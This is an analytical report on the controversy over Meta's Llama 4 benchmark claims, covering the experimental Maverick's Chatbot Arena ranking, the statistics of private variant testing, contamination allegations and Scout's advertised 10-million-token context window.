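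A hurried reader of Meta's announcement would conclude that the Maverick on offer was the second-best model on Chatbot Arena. A careful reader could also reasonably have thought that the "chat version" and the download were the same model. Developers often publish a raw model alongside a version trained for conversation, and readers would naturally take "chat version" to mean the latter. Meta had used the name this way for Llama 2, and further down the same announcement it called the Maverick it was releasing an "industry-leading, general-purpose chat model".

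The word "experimental" is a better hint, but still a weak one. FastML estimated that about half of the models on the leaderboard had "experimental", "preview" or something similar in their names. It thought that people might well be getting something different in normal use, and that they rarely cared as long as the model was good. Regular visitors had therefore learned to ignore such labels.

The Verge reported that Meta's fine print also described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality," and Interconnects pointed readers to the small type beneath Meta's chart. This is the most informative part of the disclosure because it shows that Meta had specially modified the model. But Meta left out what developers most needed to know, that the model in the chart was not available, though it could have said so in about six words.

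The cost comparison adds to the problem, because a performance-to-cost ratio is only useful if both figures describe the same model. Hosting companies charge by the token, so an answer three times as long costs roughly three times as much, and the experimental Maverick almost always wrote more than the released one. FastML noticed that Meta's chart of performance against price also put Llama on top by leaving out Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model ranked above the experimental Maverick.

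Willison, a well-informed reader, missed the phrase when he first read Meta's announcement. He is only one reader, but most of Meta's audience would have read it less closely.

None of this proves that Meta set out to deceive. Meta put the word "experimental" in the same sentence as the score and in the model's public name, and outsiders discovered the difference within two days by reading Meta's own documents. A company determined to hide the switch would have disclosed less. But the wording does show that Meta knew it was advertising a different version and chose not to make this plain, which misled readers whether or not anyone at Meta intended it.

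Zuckerberg told Patel that optimising too much for benchmarks of this kind had "led us astray", and that it had not produced the best product or the most use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. If Meta had already learned this by the launch, it was advertising a kind of performance that it did not consider a good guide to quality.

### What the leaderboard's rules required

LMArena's policy, dating from March 2024 and updated by LMSYS that May, restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could get through open weights, an API or a public service. Any other model counted as unreleased, and its score was supposed to stay private. The Verge reported that Meta's conduct was not explicitly against LMArena's rules, and Heise agreed that nothing specifically forbade customised models. Both are right about what a developer could submit, but the policy also limited what the site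 could list.

The experimental Maverick appears to have been unreleased under this definition, although it had a public name and rank. The clause about services is the only obvious way it could count as released. Meta was already offering Llama 4 through its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and if the assistant had been running the experimental version, the listing would have been legitimate. Meta did not claim this in its statement to The Verge. It described the model as one it had "experimented with", and contrasted it with the open version it had now released.

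The listing, then, appears to have broken LMArena's policy, but LMArena controlled the list, which makes it harder to argue that Meta broke a rule. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match its expectations, but the policy described what would happen to developers' models and did not make developers responsible for enforcing it. Meta's responsibility depends largely on what it told LMArena about its plans for the experimental version, which LMArena did not address in its public statement. If Meta let the site's staff believe that it was about to release this model, it deserves most of the blame, but if the staff knew that it wasn't, they chose to list an ineligible model.

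An innocent mix-up is also possible. Under LMArena's policy, if a developer released a model during a private test, the site would immediately switch it to the public process. Meta had been testing many private variants in the weeks before the launch. Once it released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena's staff may have treated the experimental version as the same model and moved it onto the public list. This is a guess, but it would explain how LMArena could have broken its own clear rule by accident.

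LMArena could have caught the problem easily. The entry's name ended in "03-26-Experimental" and the download had a different name, so comparing the two would have been enough to prompt it to question Meta. The site also had good reason to be careful about versions, since two releases of GPT-4 had earned quite different scores there in 2023.

LMArena therefore bears considerable responsibility, though that doesn't excuse the announcement, which Meta wrote knowing which model it was releasing. A reader who checked the leaderboard to verify Meta's claim would have found the experimental Maverick in second place, on a list that was supposed to contain only models people could use. LMArena could have asked for the released version at the start, since it needed only a few days after the complaints to collect enough votes to rank it.

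## How much can testing many private versions raise a score?

A developer that tests 27 equally good versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the highest score can expect to gain about 10 to 15 points from luck. If voters prefer some versions to others, the developer can gain several times as much, but most of that gain is real and will remain as more people vote. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the thirty-place gap between the experimental and released Mavericks, and most of the rest probably came from deliberate tuning.

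In spring 2025, LMArena and Singh and colleagues published estimates of the gain that differed by roughly a factor of ten, mostly because the two groups were measuring different things. Singh and colleagues assumed variants that differ in true appeal for their best-known figure, 100 points, while LMArena assumed identical variants for its figure, 11 points.

### How the private variants came to light

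LMArena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to look for private variants on the site itself. Between January and March 2025 they ran a script that collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

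Most of the private variants named their maker in their replies. One called kronus gave answers like "Llama, trained by Meta" 73 times. The researchers used these replies to attribute 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but could not identify the maker of another 14. They date Meta's 27 to March, although at least two were already on the site in February. They also collected about 500 battles from the site's separate leaderboard for questions about images and found 16 more Meta variants there, for a total of 43.

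A model's account of its origin is weak evidence. LMArena's experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, mostly called themselves ChatGPT. Other companies can also build on Llama's open weights, so a model that calls itself Llama may not be Meta's. Some of the 27 attributions rest on only one or two replies. But LMArena knows who submitted each variant, and its point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did not dispute the figure of 27.

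Meta may well have tested more private variants than the scrapes found, because the scrapes appear to have missed some of Cohere's. They found six from Cohere, whereas LMArena counted nine, though over a slightly longer period.

Eight of the study's thirteen authors work at Cohere or its research arm, and a ninth is at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the leaderboard. Cohere's private variants were partly an experiment for the study. The researchers' stake in the rankings matters little for the count, which LMArena could easily have corrected, but more for the simulations, where they had to choose their own assumptions.

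Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta chose the highest-scoring variant, or which variant became the experimental Maverick. Later papers are less careful. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, write that Meta tested 27 variants and "released the best". It is reasonable to guess that Meta advertised the best variant, but Meta did not release the experimental Maverick.

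The replies show that the 27 variants were not near-copies of each other. Kronus answered in a few words, while a variant called spider opened with "Very direct and refreshing!" and explained at length how Meta had trained it. People complained about the same habits in the experimental Maverick. Spider may have been that model or an earlier version of it, but nobody has shown this.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

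If a developer submits $N$ equally good variants, their scores will still differ because different visitors vote on each one. The highest score is never lower than the first variant's score and is sometimes higher, so it is higher on average. If the developer publishes the highest score as though it were the only one, readers will on average overestimate the model, an error called selection bias.

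To see how large the error is, let $F(x)$ be the probability that one variant scores $x$ or less. If the scores are independent, the probability that all $N$ variants score $x$ or less is $F(x)^N$. Singh and colleagues show that the expected gain from taking the highest score is

$$E[\text{highest score}] - E[\text{single score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right)dx$$

A probability between 0 and 1 gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the gain is positive for any $N$ of 2 or more. For example, if each variant has a 90% chance of scoring below some level, the chance that all 27 score below it is about 6%.

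When the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is a fixed number of standard deviations:

| Variants tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation.

For a model whose opponents are evenly matched with it and have known scores, the standard deviation is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, or 10 points after about 1,200 votes. A developer testing 27 identical variants with that many votes each would expect its best score to be about 20 points too high.

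Now suppose that the variants also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The two sources of variation combine as

$$\sqrt{20^2+10^2} \approx 22.4$$

and the expected gain from choosing the best of 27 is about 45 points. Real differences make up 400 of the 500 units of variance, so on average they account for four-fifths of the gain. That makes about 36 points of real appeal and 9 points of luck.

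Luck adds fewer points here than the 20 in the first example, even though the votes are just as noisy, because the top score now usually belongs to a variant that people do prefer. With more votes, the 9 points from luck will tend to disappear and the 36 points will remain.

Leaderboards have a milder form of this problem even without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favours the lucky ones, so the top model has probably had some good luck even if each model is tested only once. A developer that has already picked its best private score adds a second round of selection.

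### What luck was worth on Chatbot Arena

LMArena set out its technical objections in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note named after the chart of the critics' simulation. LMArena started from real Chatbot Arena data and simulated submitting the same model many times. After 50 submissions with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues consider the same case and get 17.7 points using the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is accurate only for very large $N$. With the exact multiplier of 2.25, their assumptions give about 14 points. The two sides' estimates for identical variants therefore differ by only about 3 points.

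A third estimate comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which resampled 4,676 Chatbot Arena battles. Messing estimated how much a developer with 27 variants would gain from luck, first with the few votes per model in that sample and then with the number a model typically had when it joined the leaderboard.

| Estimate | Variants | Votes for each | Points gained from luck |
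|---|---|---|---|
| Exact multiplier | 27 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Exact multiplier | 27 | 3,000 | 13 |
| Exact multiplier | 50 | 3,000 | 14 |
| Singh and colleagues, approximation | 50 | 3,000 | 18 |
| LMArena, simulation | 50 | 3,000 | 11 |
| Messing, projection | 27 | 3,464 | 10 |
| Messing, small sample | 27 | 163 | 45 |

The exact multiplier gives slightly higher figures than LMArena and Messing do, possibly because it does not account for ties, which make a score less noisy. The row for 2,000 votes is probably the most relevant to Llama 4, because LMArena required that many votes before it announced a privately tested model's score.

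Yang and Chen suggest that 27 related variants may give a developer fewer than 27 independent chances at a high score. On a fixed benchmark, versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so they are lucky or unlucky together. In the scenarios Yang and Chen consider, 27 such variants require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. This probably matters less on Chatbot Arena, where each variant gets its own visitors and prompts. If it applied there too, luck would raise the score by even less than the table suggests.

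Fresh votes correct the error, as LMArena argues. If a model's score is 16 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 votes will reduce the error to about 8 points on average, and a total of 20,000 will reduce it to under 2. But developers advertise their scores at launch, when the error is largest, and few readers will check the leaderboard again a month later. LMArena partly conceded this when it promised to mark some scores as provisional until fresh votes came in.

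### The 100-point simulation

Singh and colleagues give a much larger figure in their main text, and it drew the most attention. They write that testing just 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In their simulation, they drew each variant's true score from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for every number of variants from 1 to 50.

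LMArena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily and that it determined the result. Ten variants give a gain of 1.54 standard deviations, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. Two variants drawn at random would then typically be 73 points apart, which seems like a lot for candidates from the same development effort. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the gain would be only 15.

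The paper is also inconsistent about what the simulation found. Even in the revised version, the main text gives a gain of 100 points for 10 variants, while an appendix describes the same chart as showing 50 points for 20. The appendix's figures imply a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is much easier to believe. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* describes the disputed claim as a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, which matches neither passage.

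Testing ten barely different versions, with 3,000 votes each, would raise a model's score by only about 10 points, all from luck. The simulation does not support The Decoder's stronger claim that ten entries could gain a model around 100 points even if the versions barely differed.

LMArena's more fundamental objection was that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between models. The simulation has no votes, so a variant can't score highest through lucky votes. The highest score goes to the variant that people would like best, and LMArena regards finding that variant as the purpose of private testing.

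This defence fails for Llama 4, because Meta did not release the variant it advertised. It also assumes that Chatbot Arena's voters are good judges of which model is best. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, began to doubt this when a Gemini model ranked far above its nearest rival but disappointed him in use, while Claude 3.5, one of the best models in his experience, ranked much lower.

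Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer that tests many models from a weaker family and overtakes a stronger rival that submits only one. This result depends less on the exact size of the gain. The NeurIPS slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues include this simulation but give no headline figure for the points gained.

This is the better argument, but mainly about fairness. The winning variant may really be the more popular of the two models on the leaderboard. The stronger rival developer loses because it did not test its other candidates. Whether that is unfair depends on whether it knew it was allowed to.

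### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on Chatbot Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models had scores between those two.

LMArena replied that it had given the researchers the margins of error and they had left them out. It put the scores at 1069, give or take 27 points, and 1054, with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. These ranges overlap heavily. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 15 points apart about a third of the time.

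Both sides can be right about this test. The gap is noise, as LMArena says, but a developer that publishes only the better score still benefits from it. The test exaggerates the usual benefit, though, because margins this wide suggest that each copy received only about 600 to 1,200 votes. A developer that waited for 3,000 votes would see a smaller gap.

For the second test, the researchers submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. LMArena's reply gives no margins of error for this pair. If the margins were about as wide as those for the smaller model, the 38-point gap would be a little over two standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version.

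Taken at face value, this result suggests that the true appeal of sibling models varies with a standard deviation of very roughly 25 points. That is close to the 27 points implied by the appendix and far below the 65 needed for the 100-point claim. But it comes from a single pair, and another pair could easily have given 10 points or 50. The researchers also chose the two versions strategically and describe the scores as "the extreme ends" of what they obtained.

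### What a developer can learn from the votes

The calculations so far assume that a developer makes all its variants first and then picks one. A developer can also study the results, train a better variant and test again. Yang and Chen exclude this case from their statistical guarantee, and the gain could be larger than the formula for the best of 27 gives.

Private variants give a developer many prompts to learn from, because a developer that serves a model through its own API sees every prompt visitors send to it. On 12 March 2025, three of Meta's variants accounted for 59 of the 304 model appearances in the battles that Singh and colleagues collected. The researchers report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three.

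Old prompts help developers prepare for Chatbot Arena because visitors repeat some of them, though most of the site's prompts are new. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received, about a fifth of the prompts in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to choose the better answer.

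| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, hence the paper's claim of a 112% gain. This would be worth about 200 points under the formula for Arena scores. The extra training data made the model much better at one kind of test, but its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly.

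LMArena objected that the experiment isn't reliable evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a model, with no human votes. The researchers point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing ordinary models, so it doesn't show that a model trained specifically on Arena data would impress people as much as it impressed GPT-4o.

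The experiment's other training examples came from a mixture that emphasised instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. There was no fourth copy trained on ordinary conversations from another source. Such a copy might have improved a lot too, which would mean that much of the gain came from practice at open-ended chat. The 200 points therefore suggest that training can matter far more than luck, but they are not an estimate of the gain among human voters.

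Singh and colleagues think developers probably make active use of their Arena data, but they have no direct evidence that Meta trained the experimental Maverick on it. Meta could also have learned from the results without training on the prompts. For example, if a chatty variant scored well in early March, its developers would know which style to pursue in the next one.

### How much of Maverick's gap this explains

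In the live tests, a gap of 17 points covered five places and a gap of 38 points covered ten, so thirty places might represent around 110 points. This estimate is rough because models are not evenly spaced along the leaderboard and the Aya models were in a different part of it.

Luck could account for about 16 of those points if Meta's 27 variants were equally good and had 2,000 votes each. They clearly weren't equally good, so luck would have contributed less. If their true appeal had a standard deviation of 25 points, the highest-scoring variant would beat the average one by about 52 points, with fewer than 5 of these due to luck. Nearly 60 points would still be unexplained.

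The remainder could be smaller if the released Maverick was less appealing to voters than Meta's average variant. Meta might have chosen it for its reasoning or coding and accepted a duller style. The gap between the best and worst of 27 variants is twice the gap between the best and the average, so ordinary variation could account for nearly all of the 110 points, but only if Meta released one of the variants that voters liked least.

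The experimental Maverick's answers are better evidence of tuning than this arithmetic, because lucky votes wouldn't make them consistently longer and more enthusiastic, even if they raised the model's score. Zuckerberg also later spoke of tuning a version to reach the top. A score that was mostly luck should have fallen as votes accumulated, but the model still ranked near the top in a later analysis.

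Private testing may still have been important to Meta's result, because it could show the company before the launch which style of answer people preferred. In that case, Meta would have benefited from the 27 variants mainly by learning what to build, and only slightly from the few extra points a lucky score added.

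## Were Meta's other published results sound?

Outsiders who tested the released Maverick got scores within about four points of Meta's on three of the main text and coding benchmarks. The results table Meta published at launch therefore seems to describe roughly the model people could download, unlike the Chatbot Arena score. Meta had much less support for its claim that Scout could work with 10 million tokens of input. The most serious accusation, that Meta trained its models on test questions, rests on one anonymous, unverified post.

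### Four ways to inflate a score

People who accused Meta of gaming benchmarks often ran together four practices that leave different traces.

| Practice | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Training on the test set | High scores on the published questions and a sharp drop on lightly altered copies |
| Tuning towards a benchmark's style | Answers full of whatever the graders reward, and a lower score once they discount it |
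| Using a different model for each benchmark | A set of published scores that no single released model can match |
| Choosing favourable test settings | A score that falls when someone changes the prompt, the number of attempts or the grading rule |

Meta tuned the experimental Maverick for style. Such tuning would do little to raise scores on most of Meta's other benchmarks, because a multiple-choice question has a fixed answer and a cheerful tone doesn't affect the score.

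Anyone with the released weights can rerun a benchmark, which may reveal that Meta's score came from a model other than the one released or from favourable settings. But a rerun can't reveal training on the test set, because any answers the model memorised are in its weights and will raise an independent tester's score as much as they raised Meta's.

Altered questions get around this problem. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public set of mathematics problems, and rewrote each in two ways. The simple changes keep the original method of solution valid, so a model that learned the method should still solve the problem, unlike one that memorised the answer. The hard changes are also small, but they make the original method useless. Many models did significantly worse on the hard versions, often because they applied a familiar method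 without checking that it still fitted. A drop on the hard versions is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but an unusually large drop on the simple versions would be much more suspicious.

A controlled experiment supports the logic. In *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, researchers deliberately put test questions into the training data. One of their test sets was WinoGrande, which pairs each question with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. A classic example of such a pair asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" (the trophy) and in the same sentence ending "too small" (the suitcase). Training on one question in a pair did not help the models answer the other.

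A benchmark's makers can also prepare in advance to detect models that trained on the test. *DyePack* (2025) describes adding extra items with a hidden pattern and randomly chosen "correct" answers, which a model could learn only by training on them. If there are eight such patterns with ten possible answers each, a model without that training would match all eight about once in 100 million tries. Existing public benchmarks contain no such items, so the method could not settle the argument about Llama 4.

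Meta could have helped readers judge its results by measuring how much of each test set appeared in its training data. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave Meta no credit on this point. It also gave no credit for reproducibility, because Meta had not published the code and prompts behind its results.

Meta said it trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, so some accidental overlap with benchmark tests is likely. Beebom described an earlier study that found over half of the test samples from several key benchmarks in the training data of the first Llama model. Susan Zhang, a former Meta researcher now at Google DeepMind, joked that the Llama 4 team should at least cite this "previous work". Beebom took the joke to suggest a deliberate strategy, but careless filtering would produce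 the same overlap.

### The post on 1point3acres

The accusation that Meta deliberately trained on test sets appeared on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum popular in North America, the day after the release. It reached English readers through a translation on Reddit.

The poster, supposedly a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation, wrote that Llama 4 still lagged far behind the best open models after repeated training. According to the post, company leadership then suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training so that the results would look presentable across many measures, and the team had a deadline at the end of April. The poster claimed to have submitted their resignation over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name out of Llama 4's technical report.

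The English versions differ on two important points. In the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, Meta might stop further investment if the team missed the deadline, while the version that FastML copied from Reddit has only "dire consequences". In Neowin's translation, the poster reports having heard that Meta's vice president of AI resigned for the same reason. In FastML's version, the resignation and its motive are stated as fact.

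The poster wrote that Meta's leadership suggested mixing test sets into the training data, but didn't say whether anyone did so or which benchmarks were involved. So even if the post is true, it does not establish that Meta trained on test sets. Beebom soon blurred this distinction by reporting that the leadership had allegedly mixed in the test sets.

The idea is at least technically credible. A few thousand test questions would be a tiny fraction of 22 trillion tokens, but they could be a substantial part of a light round of post-training. *DyePack* simulated contamination in much this way, by training finished models on a test set for a single pass.

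The journalists and bloggers who repeated the story did not establish who the poster was, or whether that person had worked at Meta, contributed to Llama 4 or resigned. VentureBeat called the post unverified and emailed Meta about it, but had not received a reply when it published. FastML warned that the post might be bait.

Two details are a little odd. The poster claimed to be currently in academia, which is possible for a Meta researcher but unusual. Meta also released the models more than three weeks before the supposed deadline, which doesn't fit well with a team desperate to reach its targets in time, though the deadline may have been for something else.

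Al-Dahle flatly denied the post's allegation, and so did a less senior employee, Licheng Yu. DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*, a republished summary of a Chinese article, reports that Yu replied on the forum under a real name and denied that the team had overfitted to test sets. Yu had led the text-and-image reinforcement learning stage for both Scout and Maverick, and so had worked on the part of training in question. Yu also had an obvious interest in defending the work, and might not have known what went into every other stage. Still, Yu's name and role are known, so the denial deserves more weight than an anonymous post by someone whose role nobody has confirmed.

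### Joelle Pineau's departure

Many readers took the vice president in the post to be Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research. This made the rumour much more believable, because Pineau was leaving Meta. The Associated Press (2025) reported that she had announced her departure on 1 April, four days before the release.

The criticism of Llama 4 therefore can't have prompted Pineau's resignation. But the dates don't rule out the poster's version, in which the objectionable suggestion came before the launch and she could have heard of it in March.

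Pineau's job is better evidence on whether she resigned over Llama 4's benchmark results. She led FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, while a separate product organisation under Al-Dahle built Llama 4. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) reports that FAIR developed the first two generations of Llama but was mostly on the sidelines after that. Pineau was not responsible for those results, and resigning over them would have meant resigning over another team's work.

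Pineau gave a different reason. She told Goldman that she remained very enthusiastic about Meta's AI work and strategy, and that "the time was simply right for me personally to refocus my energy". In her LinkedIn post, reproduced in Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure*, she wrote that it was time to create space for others and that her last day would be 30 May.

Departing executives are usually polite, so these statements alone prove little. But VentureBeat noted that Pineau also promoted the Llama 4 release that weekend, which would be strange if she had resigned over it. She may have left for a more ordinary reason, since former employees told Goldman that FAIR had been declining for years as Meta moved its attention and computing power to products. The only evidence connecting her departure to test sets is one sentence by an anonymous poster who, according to one translation,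 was repeating hearsay.

### What Yann LeCun's statement supports

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded in a Financial Times interview, Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

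LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, and was about to run FAIR temporarily while Meta looked for Pineau's successor. He also described how upset Zuckerberg had been, which suggests he knew something about how Meta's leadership reacted. Meta's reputation in AI was partly based on his own, so he had some reason not to criticise the company.

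But LeCun did not lead the team that built Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may have been repeating what colleagues told him, or public reports from April.

LeCun was also leaving Meta unhappily. The company had put the much younger Alexandr Wang above him, and he complained in the interview about Wang's lack of research experience. He thinks large language models will not lead to superintelligence, and his new company is developing an alternative to them. These circumstances don't make his statement false, but they gave him less reason than most people to be generous about Llama 4.

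Read literally, LeCun's statement supports only one of the four practices, using a different model for each benchmark. He didn't mention training on test sets, so headlines that treated his words as confirmation of the whole scandal went too far. He may also have added little, because Meta had used one version of Maverick for Chatbot Arena and presumably another for the rest of its table, and that alone would fit his description. His plural "benchmarks" may mean there were more special versions, but he gave no examples in the published quotations.

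Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in several areas. That claim goes further than the known evidence. Meta had acknowledged using one chat-optimised version on one leaderboard, and LeCun was speaking for himself as he was leaving the company.

### Meta's table and independent results

If Meta had used special models for many rows of its table, the released Maverick should have scored clearly lower when other people tested it. The table below compares some of Meta's figures with independent ones from two sources, both titled *Llama 4 Maverick*. One is a page by the research group Epoch AI, and the other is from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications. MindStudio's figures appear to come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

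| Benchmark | What it tests | Meta's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 80.5% | 80.9% (MindStudio) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 69.8% | 67% (Epoch AI), 67.1% (MindStudio) |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 43.4% | 39.7% (MindStudio) |

These gaps are small. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so Meta's reported score is about five questions higher than the independent testers'. Independent testers differ from each other by as much. Vals AI, another testing company, gave Maverick 85.2% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, while MindStudio lists 88.9%.

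The two shortfalls could come from the kind of fudging LeCun described, in which case "a little bit" would be a fair description. Differences in prompts or grading would explain them equally well. The LiveCodeBench comparison is especially rough because the benchmark keeps adding problems, so the two scores may cover different months. The comparisons also exclude image tests, which make up five of the eleven rows in Meta's table for the finished models.

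Maverick scored 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, against 27.7% for Llama 3.1 405B. A gain of that size is hard to attribute to test questions picked up by accident from the web. Meta used problems dated from October 2024 to February 2025, and Maverick's knowledge cutoff is August 2024, so its initial training is unlikely to have included the answers by accident, although someone could have added them in post-training.

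Meta's settings were also fairly strict. In the notes to its table, Meta reported that it gave the models no worked examples and did not use majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts. Both techniques often raise scores. For LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, where scores vary a lot from run to run, Meta averaged several runs instead of reporting the highest score.

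Seemingly minor settings can change a score by more than any of these gaps. Artificial Analysis at first marked some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong because the models wrote "The best answer is A", a wording its grader did not accept. The Decoder reports that once Artificial Analysis fixed this, Scout rose from 36 to 43 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from seven tests, and Maverick rose from 49 to 50. The fix affected only MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond. If the index weights its seven tests equally, Scout must have gained an average of about 25 points on those two, with no change to the model.

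Meta was more selective in its choice of rivals. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta compared Scout with Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The Gemma and Mistral models are larger than Scout if only Scout's 17 billion active parameters are counted, but Scout is about four times their size if all 109 billion are. Both counts are legitimate, and Meta picked the one that favoured Scout.

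The text of the announcement was also rosier than the table. Meta called Scout "more powerful than all previous generation Llama models". By Meta's own figures, Scout scored 32.8% on LiveCodeBench and Llama 3.3 70B scored 33.3%, and Scout was also half a point behind on MGSM, a test of mathematics in several languages. These differences are trivial, but they suggest that Meta reported its results as they came out and did the embellishing in the prose. (Outsiders could not check the claim that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on some science and mathematics tests, since Meta had not released it.)

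Maverick did much worse on some tests that Meta left out of its table. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding tasks in several languages, it solved 16%. FastML compared this to the score of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an older model less than a tenth of Maverick's size. An OpenAI model released nine days after Maverick did about as well on GPQA Diamond, scoring 66%, but solved 32% of the Aider tasks, according to Epoch AI.

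Good scores on famous tests and poor ones elsewhere could be a sign of contamination, or of a model that is good at short, self-contained questions and bad at editing code. The Aider result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and faulty early implementations may also have lowered it.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, a respectable position but well short of second place. Maverick and DeepSeek's V3 are tied on the index, which is consistent with one of Meta's central claims, that the two models were comparable. Artificial Analysis scored Maverick slightly below the newest V3, at 50 points to 53. By late 2026 Maverick had dropped to 160th of 248 on Epoch AI's index, level with Qwen3-8B, which has about a fiftieth as many total parameters.

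### Scout's 10-million-token context window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Meta advertised an "industry-leading" window of 10 million tokens for Scout, up from 128,000 for Llama 3. Ten million tokens is about 7 million words of English, or several dozen long novels. Meta suggested uses such as summarising many documents together and "reasoning over vast codebases".

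Meta had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, about 2.6% of the advertised length. To handle longer inputs, the model had to generalise to lengths it had not been trained on, which is difficult.

A language model needs some way of representing the order of words. Most of Scout's layers use rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between two tokens as an angle of rotation. At distances far beyond those in training, the angles occur in combinations that the model has not learned to interpret. To address this, Meta interleaved layers that have no position embeddings and therefore avoid the problem.

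The other difficulty is that attention gets diluted. When a model processes a token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens. With 39 times as many tokens, the few relevant ones may get too small a share. Meta therefore rescaled the attention when running the model on long inputs to counteract this.

These techniques are sensible, and Meta cited two tests of how well they worked. The first was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester hides a sentence in a very long text and asks the model to retrieve it. A correct answer shows that the model can retrieve information from far back in the text. But the hidden sentence usually stands out from its surroundings, and the model only has to find and repeat it. It doesn't have to connect the sentence to anything else, or notice that a later passage contradicts it.

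The second test measured how well Scout predicted each next token in 10 million tokens of code. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average prediction loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss stays low as the text grows, the model has not broken down at unfamiliar lengths, and that is a real achievement. It doesn't follow that the model is using the whole text. Code is repetitive, and a programmer can guess most of the next few characters from the lines just above. A model that ignored everything except the last 100,000 tokens could still get a low loss.

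Suppose that one token in every thousand depends on something millions of tokens earlier, such as the definition of a function. A model that can still use the definition gives the right token a probability of 90%, and a model that has lost it gives 1%. Losing the definition raises the loss on that token by $\ln(0.90/0.01)$, or about 4.5, but raises the average loss over a thousand tokens by only 0.0045. That difference would be almost invisible on a chart, even though the second model would be useless for the question a developer wanted to ask.

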